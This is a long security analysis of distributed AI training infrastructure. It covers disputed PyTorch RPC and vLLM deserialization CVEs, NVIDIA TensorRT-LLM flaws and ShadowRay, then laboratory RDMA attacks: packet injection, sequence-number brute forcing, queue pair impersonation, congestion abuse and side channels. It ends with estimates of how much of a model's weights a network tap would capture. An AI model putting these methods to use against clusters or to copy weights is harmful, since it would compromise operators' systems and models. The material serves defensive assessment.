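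The published demonstration, which Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection* (2024) reproduces, uses two machines and shows that a worker that joins a job in the normal way can take over the master. In many jobs, every process runs the same script under the same account, so a hostile worker would gain another machine but few new permissions. The demonstration doesn't show whether an outsider can get into the group. PyTorch's own policy is stronger evidence on that question, since it concedes that anyone with network access can run code.

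### CVE-2024-5480, from a score of 10 to rejection

A researcher reported the problem on April 12, 2024 and, according to Arghire, received a $1,500 reward. Protect AI dates its public disclosure to May 31. Huntr, which can also issue CVE numbers, published the entry on June 6, according to the change history of *CVE-2024-5480* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

The entry had the maximum score of 10.0. According to the score's components, preserved in faster.cz's *CVE-2024-5480*, an attacker can work over a network, needs no account, doesn't need to trick anyone, and can do damage beyond the vulnerable program.

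Advisories soon differed on which versions had the flaw. The original description covered versions "prior to 2.2.2", which implies that 2.2.2 contained a fix. Benatto (2024), in Red Hat's bug tracker, also listed 2.2.2 as the fixed version, but Protect AI and Arghire listed it as affected. AhnLab's *PyTorch’s torch.distributed.rpc framework security update advisory* told users to install 2.2.3 or 2.3.1.

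Almost certainly, none of these versions contained a fix. Five days after publication, a developer at Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, checked the changes up to 2.2.2 and could not find one. Bonaccorso (2024), in *Bug#1072969*, warned colleagues not to trust the version numbers in CVE descriptions. Snyk, which sells scanning tools, later revoked its advisory, stating that no fixed version existed and that the behavior was "deemed not a vulnerability". A later report described the same kind of object as dangerous in versions up to 2.3.1, one of the two releases that AhnLab had recommended as a fix. Version 2.2.2 may have entered the record only because it was the newest release when the researcher tested PyTorch.

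Bonaccorso closed the Debian report on October 1, 2024, calling it a non-issue and linking to PyTorch's security policy. Huntr rejected the CVE the next day. These advisories don't date the policy's warning about distributed features, so they don't show whether PyTorch's developers wrote it before or after the April report.

NVD keeps rejected entries but leaves them out of its search results by default, so someone who searched for PyTorch flaws after October 2024 would not normally have found this one.

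### CVE-2024-7804 and CVE-2024-48063

After that rejection, Huntr published a very similar entry, CVE-2024-7804, on March 20, 2025, with a score of 9.8. It also concerned the PythonUDF, but this time the complaint was about unpacking the object without a security check rather than about the choice of function. Huntr rejected this entry on April 1, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025).

GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) includes a notice that the advisory "describes known functionality of PyTorch". In May 2026 the page still had a "critical" rating and stated that no solution was available. Both statements are accurate, but they give little help to a reader who wants to know what to do.

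CVE-2024-48063 concerns RemoteModule, a feature built on RPC that places part of a neural network on another worker. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE catalogue, issued the number itself in late October 2024. Within three days, according to faster.cz's *CVE-2024-48063* (2024), the entry gained a note that "multiple parties" disputed it because the behavior was intended. A disputed entry stays in the catalogue with its score and description. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* argues that MITRE should reject the entry, as huntr did with CVE-2024-5480, and notes that Debian had contacted MITRE. In August 2026 the entry was still listed as disputed rather than rejected, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-48063* (2024).

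The version numbers conflict here too. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) lists the flaw as fixed in PyTorch 2.5.0, but Debian lists its 2.6.0 package as still vulnerable, though it rates the flaw unimportant. An operator who trusted the OSV entry might upgrade to 2.5.0 and believe that RPC was now safe on an open network, which contradicts the security policy for 2.6.0.

### Whether documented behavior can be a vulnerability

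The argument for rejecting these reports is that RPC is designed to run functions for other machines, so it will run harmful ones if a hostile machine can reach it. PyTorch tells users to keep such machines off the network, and on this view, a user who ignores that instruction has a configuration problem.

PyTorch's developers do accept reports about protections that fail. For example, PyTorch has an option for loading model files that is meant to block hidden code. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* describes how a malicious file could corrupt memory despite this option, and possibly run code. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. RPC has no comparable protection for an attacker to bypass.

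False alarms also create unnecessary work. Scanners generally work from version numbers, so an entry like this triggers a warning for everyone who has installed PyTorch, including people who never use RPC. The person who started the forum thread *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan* was only using pre-trained models and had upgraded from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 to get rid of the warning, but it remained. In *Bug 2291226*, Benatto (2024) filed CVE-2024-5480 against the PyTorch package in Fedora, another version of Linux. The package's maintainer closed the report because the package did not include the distributed features.

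Critics reply that many users never read the conditions, and that removing or disputing an entry also removes the warning that might have led them to read them. The forum thread gives this some support. After the user pointed to the security policy, the team responsible for the scanner removed the risk flag from the PyTorch package. Nobody in the thread reports checking whether the network was trusted. Removing the flag was probably harmless for someone running pre-trained models, but it could have hidden the problem from a colleague using RPC.

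Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI work across many machines, provides much better evidence. Its developers dispute CVE-2023-48022 for nearly the same reason PyTorch's developers gave, saying that Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first attacks through this flaw to September 2023. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* attributes part of the damage to the dispute, because most static scanning tools did not report the disputed CVE and many development teams did not know it applied to them.

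Attacks continued after the flaw was publicized. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), also at Oligo, found a new campaign that used the same flaw to take over computing clusters and turn them into a self-spreading botnet. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first discovery, according to Oligo researchers quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. Many of those servers may never have been attacked. Ray's developers eventually added token authentication in version 2.52.0. GitLab's advisory recommends turning it on, which suggests that it was off by default.

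Ray is an imperfect comparison because its victims had put their servers on the public internet, whereas an attacker usually needs some access to an organization's network to reach a training job. But the case shows that thousands of servers can be left exposed despite a warning in the documentation, and that a disputed CVE may not prevent this either.

PyTorch's argument is a reasonable account of who is responsible for an attack, but a weaker defense of the design. PyTorch could require workers to prove that they know a shared key before calling anything, and RPC would still let them run any function. The lack of authentication is therefore a separate choice that the purpose of RPC does not explain.

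### How vLLM inherited the problem

The disagreement also affects programs that use PyTorch's components. The model-serving software vLLM can split work on a prompt between nodes. It must then move the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text processed so far. GitLab's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) concerns PyNcclPipe, a vLLM component that moves this cache between GPUs and sends the accompanying control messages as Python objects.

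vLLM's developers expected operators to give PyNcclPipe an address on a private network. An operator who did so would have assumed that only that network could reach the service. But PyNcclPipe relied on TCPStore, which listens on every interface whatever address it is given. Anyone who could reach the machine through another interface could send a malicious object, and vLLM would run the code in it while unpickling it.

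Combining TCPStore with vLLM's unpickling was dangerous unless strangers were kept from reaching the store. PyTorch's developers left it to the operator to keep them out, while vLLM's developers thought that the private address already did so.

According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, three parties found the flaw independently: a researcher at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, another using the name omjeki, and Russell Bryant. This suggests that a capable attacker could have found it too. The flaw affected versions from 0.6.5 up to, but not including, 0.8.5. OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv* (2025) limits it to installations that used PyNcclPipe with the V0 engine.

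vLLM's workaround, which limits the store to the chosen private interface, arrived in version 0.8.5. It shuts out the other networks but does not authenticate anyone on the private one.

The official record gives the flaw a score of 9.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* gives it 7.5 because vLLM's documentation requires a secure internal network, few people use the affected configuration, and an attacker would need access to a "misconfigured or poorly segmented system". The point about the configuration is fair, but the appeal to documentation is less convincing, because an operator could have supplied a private address as instructed and still had the port open on other addresses. Proper segmentation or a firewall would have protected them, but nothing in the setting indicated that they still needed that protection.

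The Hacker News (2025) traces one family of related flaws in other serving software to Meta's Llama framework, which received pickled objects through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, on a port open to the network. Oligo Security found the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve and Modular's Max Server. It reports that developers had copied code between projects, sometimes line for line.

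### How NVIDIA handled similar flaws

NVIDIA has been more willing than PyTorch to call this kind of behavior a vulnerability. In May 2026 it published CVE-2025-33255, about TensorRT-LLM, its software for running language models on its GPUs. According to NVIDIA's entry, reproduced in MITRE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026), the software's MPI server unpacks data unsafely, which could let an attacker run code, read or alter data, or crash the service. MPI traffic normally stays between the processes of one job. The entry covers every version before 1.2, and NVIDIA told users in its *Security Bulletin* (2026) to install version 1.2.1.

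Corgea, a security company, examined the public code changes for CVE-2026-24142, a related flaw that NVIDIA announced on the same day. The flaw affects software for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which a model generates answers and learns from ratings of them. The training processes pass "handles", references to the updated weights in GPU memory, to the software that generates the answers. TensorRT-LLM used to unpickle these handles without restriction. NVIDIA first limited unpickling to an approved list that included everything in PyTorch, then narrowed the list to the object types the handles need.

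The same approach would be harder to apply to PyTorch's RPC. A weight handle has a predictable form, so software can reject everything else, but RPC has to accept functions that programmers write themselves. NVIDIA could therefore fix the handles without breaking anything users relied on. PyTorch would have had to restrict what RPC can do or add authentication.

NVIDIA and NVD disagree about the severity of both flaws. The table includes the vLLM case for comparison.

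| Flaw | Higher score | Lower score | Reason for the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-47277 (vLLM) | 9.8, official record | 7.5, Red Hat | The attacker must be on a neighboring network, and the attack is difficult |
| CVE-2025-33255 (TensorRT-LLM, MPI server) | 9.8, NVD | 7.5, NVIDIA | The attacker must already have high privileges on the machine, and the attack is difficult |
| CVE-2026-24142 (TensorRT-LLM, handles) | 9.8, NVD | 6.3, NVIDIA | The attacker must already have privileges on the machine |

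These gaps come mostly from different assumptions about where the attacker starts. NVIDIA's assumption may be right for a server with one trusted user. Corgea argues that on a shared cluster, where customers or colleagues submit their own jobs, an ordinary user might be able to get data to the MPI server. The relevant score depends on how the operator has set up the cluster, which neither NVIDIA nor NVD can know.

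More entries followed in July 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24220* (2026) describes a TensorRT-LLM server that unpacked unauthorized ZeroMQ messages. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-24259* (2026), NVIDIA classifies another TensorRT-LLM flaw as "missing authentication for critical function". PyTorch's policy describes a similar omission as a condition of use. The number of CVEs for a product therefore depends partly on whether its developers consider missing authentication a vulnerability, and a product with few entries may still accept commands from unauthenticated senders.

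Training software also had at least one reported vulnerability in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33243* (2026) describes remote code execution "in distributed environments" through unsafe unpacking of data in NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building and training models. The flaw affects versions before 2.6.1 and has a severity score of 7.8. The description does not identify the affected component or network connection, so it is unclear whether an attacker who can reach the control port could exploit it.

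Other flaws in training software have little to do with communication between machines. For example, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Megatron-LM load_base_checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes unsafe deserialization in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large language models. The victim has to open a malicious file or page, so isolating the training network would not prevent the attack.

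### How often attackers use these flaws

Working demonstrations leave little doubt that the behavior is real, and PyTorch's developers don't contest it. But the demonstrations are almost no help in estimating how many clusters have been attacked. The history of CVE-2024-5480 at faster.cz lists a public proof of concept but no known attacks. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-33255 (GCVE-0-2025-33255)* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that found no exploitation of that flaw. But CISA made the assessment on the day NVIDIA published the flaw, when attackers had hardly had time to act on the announcement.

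Exploit forecasts don't fill this gap. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Snyk's page shows 0.04% for CVE-2024-5480, while stack.watch's *PyTorch <=2.4.1 RemoteModule Deserialization RCE* (2024) shows about 30% for CVE-2024-48063. Both entries concern PyTorch's RPC running whatever another machine sends. The estimates may come from different dates, and one entry is rejected while the other is still live, but a difference of several hundred times reflects the forecasting system more than the danger to a cluster.

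A lack of reported attacks on training jobs is only mildly reassuring. Oligo's researchers could study the Ray servers because they were on the public internet. An attack inside a company's private cluster would be much harder for outsiders to see, and the company might never notice it or choose not to disclose it.

### How much RPC matters for large training jobs

CVE-2024-5480 is probably much less important for the largest jobs than one would expect from its score, because large language-model training relies mainly on collectives rather than RPC. A job that never starts RPC has no RPC service to attack, so none of the three disputed PyTorch reports applies to it. RPC is also in maintenance mode, so new systems are unlikely to use it.

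The underlying weakness remains even without RPC. Jobs that use collectives normally still start a TCPStore, and some use PyTorch's functions for exchanging pickled objects between ranks. The vLLM flaw did not involve RPC. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate text during training, so it also brings serving software into the training cluster, possibly vLLM or TensorRT-LLM. An operator who avoids RPC may therefore still have a service on the cluster that unpickles whatever reaches its port.

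## Laboratory attacks on RDMA networks

Most of the software flaws described so far involve a program that accepts messages on an ordinary TCP port. The bulk of a training job's data travels by RDMA instead, where only the network card checks whether a packet should be accepted. In laboratory tests since 2019, researchers have injected packets into other users' connections, exhausted the cards' resources, and slowed traffic almost to a standstill. Most of these experiments used storage systems or simple benchmarks, on cards that are now several generations old, so the results may not apply to training clusters.

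### What a network card checks

In the four-rank example, when rank 1 sends the number 3 to rank 2, the network card in rank 2's node runs a fixed series of checks on the packet before writing the 3 into memory. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) gives the order of these checks, and *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu et al., 2022) explains why most of them are weak.

| Field in the packet | What the card checks | Why a match doesn't prove who sent the packet |
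|---|---|---|
| Checksums | Whether the packet arrived undamaged | The method is public, so anyone can compute a correct checksum for a forged packet |
| Routing information | Whether the sender's network address matches the one stored for this connection | The administrator of another machine can give it the victim's address |
| Queue pair number (24 bits) | Whether the connection exists | The cards in these studies assign numbers in sequence |
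| Packet sequence number (24 bits) | Whether this is the packet the card expects next | An attacker can try every value within seconds |
| Memory key (32 bits) | Whether the key is valid and this connection may use it | The key travels unencrypted, and some cards issue keys in a predictable pattern |
| Memory address | Whether the address lies inside the region that the key opens | These regions often sit at predictable addresses |

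The last two checks apply only to direct reads and writes, so a forged two-sided message needs no memory key or address.

NVIDIA states in its security guidelines for InfiniBand that the architecture's keys are "not involved in cryptographic operations" and serve as access tokens. Whoever presents the right memory key therefore gets access to the memory, and anyone who has seen the key can copy it. A cryptographic tag, by contrast, is valid only for the message it was computed from.

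Engineers have long known about this type of risk. *RFC 5042* (Pinkerton and Deleganes, 2007), a security standard for a related form of RDMA that runs over internet protocols, lists spoofing and tampering among the attacks to expect.

### How quickly sequence numbers repeat

The packet sequence number keeps packets in order. It has 24 bits, so it can take 2^24, or 16,777,216, values before it starts again. In *sRDMA*, a talk on a proposed secure version of RDMA, Taranov (2021) notes that a ConnectX-5 card can send up to 200 million packets a second. If a single connection used all that capacity, its sequence numbers would repeat after about 84 milliseconds (16,777,216 / 200,000,000 seconds).

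A card reaches that rate only with tiny messages. Training mostly sends large blocks of data in packets of up to 4,096 bytes, the largest size InfiniBand allows. A 400 Gb/s link carries about 12 million such packets a second, so the numbers would repeat after about 1.4 seconds, or later if several connections share the traffic. A training run lasts for weeks, so the numbers repeat many times either way.

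This becomes a problem when someone tries to add authentication. Suppose rank 1 attaches a tag to each packet, computed from the contents, the sequence number and a secret key. An in-path attacker cannot forge a tag, but can carry out a replay attack by recording the packet containing the 3 and sending it again when the counter returns to the same number. The tag is still correct, so rank 2's card would accept the packet and might overwrite a newer value with the old 3.

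One solution is to change the key before the numbers repeat, which at the highest packet rate would mean about twelve new keys a second for one connection. Another is a longer counter, such as the 64-bit one in sRDMA, which would take about 2,900 years to repeat at the same rate. Many ciphers also become unsafe if the sender uses the same counter value twice with one key, so encryption requires one of these solutions too.

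### ReDMArk's attackers and weaknesses

Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021), in *ReDMArk*, carried out the broadest of these studies at ETH Zurich. They considered attackers in four positions:

- T1 is an ordinary user on another machine who can run RDMA programs and connect to the victim's server.
- T2 has administrator rights on another machine and can forge packets. This is the remote administrator described earlier.
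- T3 controls the network itself, like the in-path attacker.
- T4 has planted malware on a machine that uses RDMA, and wants to get data out of it unnoticed.

Taranov and Rothenberger list ten weaknesses alongside the code they published. They differ a good deal in who could fix them.

| Weakness | What it means | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory keys lack randomness | Some keys follow a pattern | Card maker |
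| Key generation starts from a fixed state | A restart doesn't make the keys unpredictable | Card maker |
| Users share one key generator | A user's own keys give hints about other people's | Card maker |
| Memory regions sit next to each other | One address helps to locate others | Operating system or application developers |
| Queue pair numbers rise in sequence | A user's own number reveals which ones came before | Card maker |
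| The starting sequence number is fixed | Many programs always begin at the same value | Application developers |
| Attacks are hard to detect | The receiving processor does not see direct reads and writes | Mostly a consequence of RDMA's design |
| Packets have no encryption or authentication | The protocol does not provide either | Standards body and card makers |
| All connections share one protection domain | A memory key works on any of the program's connections | Application developers |
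| Implicit on-demand paging | A program can expose its whole address space at once | Application developers |

Slides that USENIX published from a 2019 workshop already listed predictable hardware-managed memory keys as a vulnerability. Many open-source programs make the problem worse by putting everything into one protection domain, a group of connections and memory regions that may be used together. RDMA also has memory windows, which can restrict access to a single connection, but Xing and colleagues found that none of the 13 publicly available RDMA systems they examined used them.

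### What the ReDMArk attacks achieved

Rothenberger and colleagues implemented six attacks. Xing and colleagues report results for cards from Broadcom and Mellanox, a company that NVIDIA has since bought.

The most serious attack was packet injection, in which an administrator of one machine impersonates another and sends packets into its connection. The attacker has to match the connection's sequence number, and the tool could try every possible value in 10 seconds on Mellanox cards and 23 seconds on Broadcom cards. These times cover only the sequence number. The attacker also needs the right queue pair number and, to write directly to memory, a valid key and address.

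In a related attack, the attacker sends a malformed packet. The victim's card treats it as an error by the legitimate sender and puts the connection into a state from which it cannot recover. An attacker can also use the weak keys and shared protection domains to read or write memory that the server meant for a different client.

Two attacks used up a card's resources. In the first, a client creates so many connections that the card runs out of queue pairs, which can keep other clients from connecting. The Broadcom cards supported only 32,707 queue pairs and the Mellanox cards 261,359, although a 24-bit number could distinguish almost 17 million. In the second, a flood of requests from one or two machines cut other clients' read throughput by a factor of eight to ten.

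The sixth attack starts with malware on a machine that uses RDMA. The malware lets the attacker's own machine read memory directly, which leaves no trace in the software logs. An attacker would use this method to steal data after breaking in by other means.

The experiments are strong evidence about the cards tested. They don't show that an attacker can quickly obtain every value needed for an arbitrary write to any RDMA program, since that also depends on how the program chooses its keys, addresses and starting numbers.

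### How NeVerMore impersonates a connection

ReDMArk's packet injection required administrator rights. A year later, in *NeVerMore*, Taranov and colleagues, largely the same team, showed that an ordinary user could inject packets from the victim's own node. They call this attacker the local user. The attack is possible because RDMA packets leave out a piece of information.

Each packet contains the number of its destination queue pair but not of its source. This saves space, and it seemed safe because a reliable RDMA connection has only two ends. The receiving card stores the sender's details when the connection is set up and treats later packets as coming from the same sender.

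Taranov's talk *Exploiting RDMA Mistakes in NVMe-oF Storage Applications* (2022) illustrates the problem with two users on one node. Suppose the victim's queue pair 100 on node A sends to queue pair 500 on node B. The attacker creates queue pair 101 on node A and gives it the same destination. Node A's card does not check whether another local connection already has that destination. Both users' packets then carry node A's address and the destination 500, but not the number of the queue pair that sent them. If the sequence number also matches, node B's card cannot tell the two users apart.

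With TCP, the operating system would prevent this attack because it doesn't let ordinary users write their own packet headers, but RDMA bypasses that safeguard. Researchers had thought it impossible to forge packets on native InfiniBand because the cards offer no way to send a hand-built packet. Taranov and colleagues instead got the card to produce a normal packet for the wrong user.

Researchers examined 31 cards of five models: Mellanox's ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx, and two from Broadcom. All the cards assigned queue pair numbers in sequence from a fixed starting number. On a ConnectX-6 Dx, the researchers' tool could try every sequence number in 1.6 seconds, about eight times faster than ReDMArk's tool. The researchers' tool worked on both InfiniBand and RoCE.

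Their main target was NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets a server use a solid-state drive in another machine as if it were its own. The operating system normally holds the connection to the remote drive and enforces file permissions. An unprivileged user who injected requests into that connection could bypass those permissions, access the drive's raw blocks and change stored data. Small writes in this protocol travel as two-sided messages, so the attacker doesn't need a memory key for them.

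The same tool also worked from another machine, but only with administrator rights, because the attacker's machine must take on the victim's network address. On InfiniBand, the subnet manager assigns addresses, and engineers generally believed that nothing else could. Taranov and colleagues found that an administrator could change a port's address and that the subnet manager took a few seconds to correct it, which was long enough to inject packets.

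A card maker could block the local attack by making the card refuse a second connection to the same destination. This would slow connection set-up and let a user learn about other people's connections from which requests the card refuses. Adding the sender's queue pair number to each packet would be more robust, but would require a change to the InfiniBand architecture. *Bedrock* instead checks the sender in programmable switches.

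### Why IPsec doesn't stop a local user

IPsec encrypts and authenticates traffic between machines, and ConnectX-6 Dx cards can apply it to RoCE. It may be an appealing solution because the administrator installs the keys and ordinary users never see them.

But an attacker on node A doesn't need the keys, because the administrator sets one IPsec policy for all traffic from node A to node B. When the attacker's queue pair sends a packet, node A's card encrypts it and adds a valid tag, just as it does for the victim. Node B's card verifies that the packet came from node A, decrypts it and delivers it to queue pair 500, because IPsec doesn't check which user of node A sent it.

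Port numbers could help separate programs in ordinary internet traffic, but RoCE uses the same destination port for everything and an arbitrary source port. IPsec also cannot interpret the queue pair number inside a RoCE packet. Taranov and colleagues tested this with an IPsec channel between two ConnectX-6 Dx cards, and their packets still got through.

IPsec works against a remote administrator, who has neither the keys nor a network card that will apply them to the attacker's packets. ReDMArk's tool failed in the same test because its hand-built packets did not comply with the IPsec policy. IPsec is therefore useful on a RoCE fabric where each node has a single user. Native InfiniBand does not support IPsec, according to Taranov's *sRDMA* talk. Stopping a local user as well would require a separate key for each connection, which sRDMA provides.

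### Slowing and disconnecting other users

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a job has an easier task. When a sender causes congestion, an RDMA network sends it a short notification, and the sender's network card slows down. These notifications are not authenticated, and their sequence number does not need to match. In a benchmark, Taranov and colleagues forged them and cut a connection's speed from 2,713 MB/s to 0.04 MB/s. The attacker needs administrator rights on a machine in the network, and IPsec stops the attack.

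An attacker needs fewer rights to send false disconnect messages. Many programs set up RDMA connections through a standard component, the connection manager, which accepted messages from any user on the network and protected them only with keys from a weak generator. An ordinary user who obtained those keys could send a false disconnect notice from any machine, even with IPsec turned on. Applications acted on the notice without verifying it and closed the connection themselves.

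A local user can also create connections until the node reaches its limit, because the limit applies to the whole system rather than to each user. When Taranov and colleagues reported the problem, card makers pointed them to a Linux feature that sets limits per user, but few administrators knew about it.

The attack in *LoRDMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant here because it needs no forged packets and the researchers measured it on training communication. It exploits the way two traffic controls interact on RoCE networks. When a switch's queue fills up, the switch signals the device before it to pause, so that no packets are lost. Separately, when a queue grows long, the switch marks the packets in it, and the network cards that sent them slow down.

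In this attack, several machines send short bursts through the same switch port at the same moment. The port fills up, and the switch signals its neighbors to pause. Queues then grow at the neighboring switches, which mark packets from senders that had nothing to do with the bursts. Those senders slow down almost at once but recover slowly, so the effect lasts much longer than the burst itself, which takes about a millisecond. Some of the affected traffic shares no link with the attacker's.

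In simulations, an attacker with about 2% of the machines affected nearly all the traffic, and average performance fell by 8% to 53%, depending on the workload. Wang and colleagues also attacked a real cloud cluster while it ran NCCL Tests, NVIDIA's benchmark for collective operations, and communication performance fell by 18% to 56%.

The benchmark measures only communication, so a training job would slow down less. If communication takes up 20% of each training step and its speed halves, the step takes 20% longer. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, this is like losing about 1,700. An operator might also mistake the slowdown for normal congestion. Encryption would not help, because the bursts are valid traffic from machines that are allowed to send it.

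### Pythia's timing side channel

A side channel reveals information indirectly, for example through how long an operation takes. *Pythia* (Tsai, Payer and Zhang, 2019) describes one in the small memory on the network card. The card keeps details of recently used memory regions there and fetches other details from the server's main memory, which takes longer. An attacker can fill the card's memory with other entries and later time a request of their own to tell whether someone else has used a particular page in the meantime.

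Tsai and colleagues studied an attack in which the attacker and victim were ordinary clients of the same server, on separate machines. They tested four types of card, in their laboratory and in a public cloud. With ConnectX-4 cards, one round of the attack took as little as 57 microseconds and gave the right answer 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also learned which entries a victim was using in Crail, a real key-value store.

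Pythia reveals which page of memory (usually 4 KB) someone accessed, but not what the page contained. This matters for a shared database, where the choice of record may be sensitive, but much less for all-reduce, because the ranks use the same buffers in the same order at each step. The attacker would also need permission to read memory on the same server, and there is no reason for a training rank to be set up to give that permission to anyone outside the job.

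### Newer cards, GPU memory and vendors' fixes

The cards in these studies range from ConnectX-3 to ConnectX-6 Dx, and the fastest clusters now use later generations, so some of the findings may be out of date. A card maker can randomize queue pair numbers and memory keys without changing the packet format, so results about predictable numbers may not apply to later cards. An operator would need to test its own cards and firmware.

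The protocol's weaknesses last longer, because new cards have to exchange packets with older ones. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which describes an open RoCE card design, still calls memory keys and sequence-number checks insufficient. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) says that RDMA lacks built-in encryption. Both statements suggest that the basic protocol had not changed, though neither reports a new attack on a new card.

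*Noisy Neighbor* (2025) examines network cards that several cloud customers share. It describes how a program in one container, an isolated environment on a shared server, could overload the card for the other containers by sending a flood of requests, or by sending small requests that each make the card process much more data than they contain. This is possible because putting customers in separate containers doesn't by itself limit how much of the card's processing capacity each one can use.

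The software that supports the card can have similar problems. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-68425* describes a flaw in how the Linux kernel handles InfiniBand management messages. An attacker on a neighboring network could send unrequested replies, and the kernel would set aside resources for them before checking whether it expected any. Unlike the missing authentication in RDMA packets, this is a bug that a software update can fix.

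With GPUDirect RDMA, the memory key grants access to a region of GPU memory. A forged write that passed all the network card's checks should therefore land on the GPU, where the operating system would have even less chance to notice it. This is an inference from how the hardware works, as Taranov and colleagues attacked storage and a bandwidth benchmark rather than a training job.

Vendors' measures, such as IPsec support on the card and per-user limits in Linux, mostly add protection around RDMA. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) proposes moving the client's RDMA software onto NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. The card could then enforce separate protection domains for each customer and issue short-lived memory keys. This would limit what an attacker could do with a stolen key, but the paper confirms that a valid key and address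 are still enough to read or write remote memory.

### What carries over to a training cluster

Silently changing a gradient would probably be harder than changing a block on a remote drive. NCCL moves its data with direct writes, so an attacker needs a valid memory key and address as well as the connection's numbers. Retrying after a wrong guess is also harder. Xing and colleagues describe an attacker who tries many keys and reconnects after each failure, which is possible when a storage server accepts new connections, but an outsider cannot make two training ranks reconnect on demand. If a bad packet breaks their connection, a process will probably fail and torchrun will restart the job.

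A crash is therefore more realistic than a precise, unnoticed change. Crashes are expensive in a large job, and an attacker could cause them repeatedly. The false disconnect notices are less of a threat to NCCL because it exchanges connection details over TCP and probably doesn't use the connection manager for its built-in transport. They could still affect the cluster's storage.

The risk also depends heavily on whether jobs share nodes. The local attacker in NeVerMore must use the same physical network card as the victim, without virtualization to separate them. Large training jobs usually fill whole nodes, and an operator can require small jobs to do the same. The table compares how much this requirement and IPsec each help. The entries for Pythia and LoRDMA under IPsec are inferences from how the attacks work.

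| Attack | What the attacker needs | Does IPsec between machines stop it? | Does giving each job whole nodes stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection from the victim's node | An ordinary account on that node | No | Yes, between different jobs |
| Injection from another machine | Administrator rights there | Yes, on RoCE | No |
| Forged congestion notifications | Administrator rights on a machine in the network | Yes, on RoCE | No |
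| False disconnect notices | An ordinary account and the connection's keys | No | No |
| Using up a node's connections | An ordinary account on that node | No | Yes, between different jobs |
| Pythia | Permission to read from the same server | No | No |
| LoRDMA | Several machines that can send at full speed | No | No |

In a cloud that rents out bare servers, allocating whole nodes can strengthen an attacker's position. Each customer has administrator rights on its own servers and could use them to attack other customers' machines over the network, unless the provider also separates customers on the fabric, for example with partition keys.

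The rule also does little against a malicious software package inside the job, which can change gradients directly without forging any packets. If the operating system reaches remote drives through the same card, the package might also use NeVerMore to get around file permissions and alter other users' data or checkpoints. An operator can prevent this by putting storage on separate cards and denying jobs direct access to those cards.

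Much of the effort in *ReDMArk*'s remote attacks and in *NeVerMore* went into finding numbers that the attacker could not see. *NeVerMore* explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot listen to the victim's traffic. An in-path attacker on an unencrypted fabric can skip that work by reading the numbers from the packets.

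## What an attacker could read from training traffic

An in-path attacker who can read the connection numbers in a packet can also read the data that follows them. In some training jobs, that data includes the model's weights.

Attackers in the other positions can read much less traffic. A switch delivers a packet only toward its destination, so a remote administrator doesn't normally receive traffic between other machines. A local user usually cannot capture packets without administrator rights, although a malicious package inside the job can copy the weights directly from memory.

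| Data | What it reveals | In-path attacker | Remote administrator | Local user | Control-port attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | Yes, if the job sends them over the fabric | Only by posing as a rank or reading its memory | Only from inside the job | No |
| Gradients | How the weights change, and sometimes the training text | Yes | Same as for weights | Only from inside the job | No |
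| Activations | Probably the text in each batch | Yes, if they cross the fabric | Same as for weights | Only from inside the job | No |
| Control messages | The number of ranks, their addresses and connection details | Yes, on the links that carry them | Yes, if the ports are reachable | Yes, if the ports are reachable | Yes |
| Packet sizes and timing | The job's layout and the approximate size of the model | Yes | Very little | Sometimes, on a shared node | Very little |

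### A 70-billion-parameter model on 64 nodes

Fully sharded training exposes the most, because the ranks repeatedly send each other the whole model in pieces. How much of it passes a given point depends on the layout of the job. Take a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) at two bytes each, or 140 GB in all, and assume the following:

- The job divides the weights evenly among 64 nodes, so each node stores about 2.2 GB.
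- Each piece that a node lacks enters the node once, and the GPUs inside share it over NVLink.
- The node has eight network ports, and the incoming data spreads evenly over them.
- The ranks send the weights uncompressed.

In one forward pass, a node receives 140 GB × 63/64, or about 138 GB. One port carries an eighth of that, about 17 GB, which takes roughly a third of a second on a 400 Gb/s link at full speed. The same amount arrives again for the backward pass.

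The even spread over ports is consistent with how Hu and colleagues describe NCCL. The library divides each collective into channels that handle separate chunks of the data, and each channel can send its data out of the node through a different network card. NCCL sets up the routes between GPUs at the start of the job and reuses them. A given port may therefore carry the same eighth of the model at every step. If so, an attacker tapping only that port would not get the rest of the model by tapping it for longer.

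The result depends even more on each piece entering the node only once. If each GPU fetched its own complete copy of the model through its own port, every port would carry nearly 138 GB, and an attacker could copy the model by tapping one cable.

### How other layouts change the result

If the eight GPUs in each node also use tensor parallelism, each GPU works on one slice of every layer and gathers only that slice, 17.5 GB in total, from the matching GPUs in the other nodes. The node still receives 138 GB. If each GPU uses its own port, an observer on one port sees the same slice of every layer each time.

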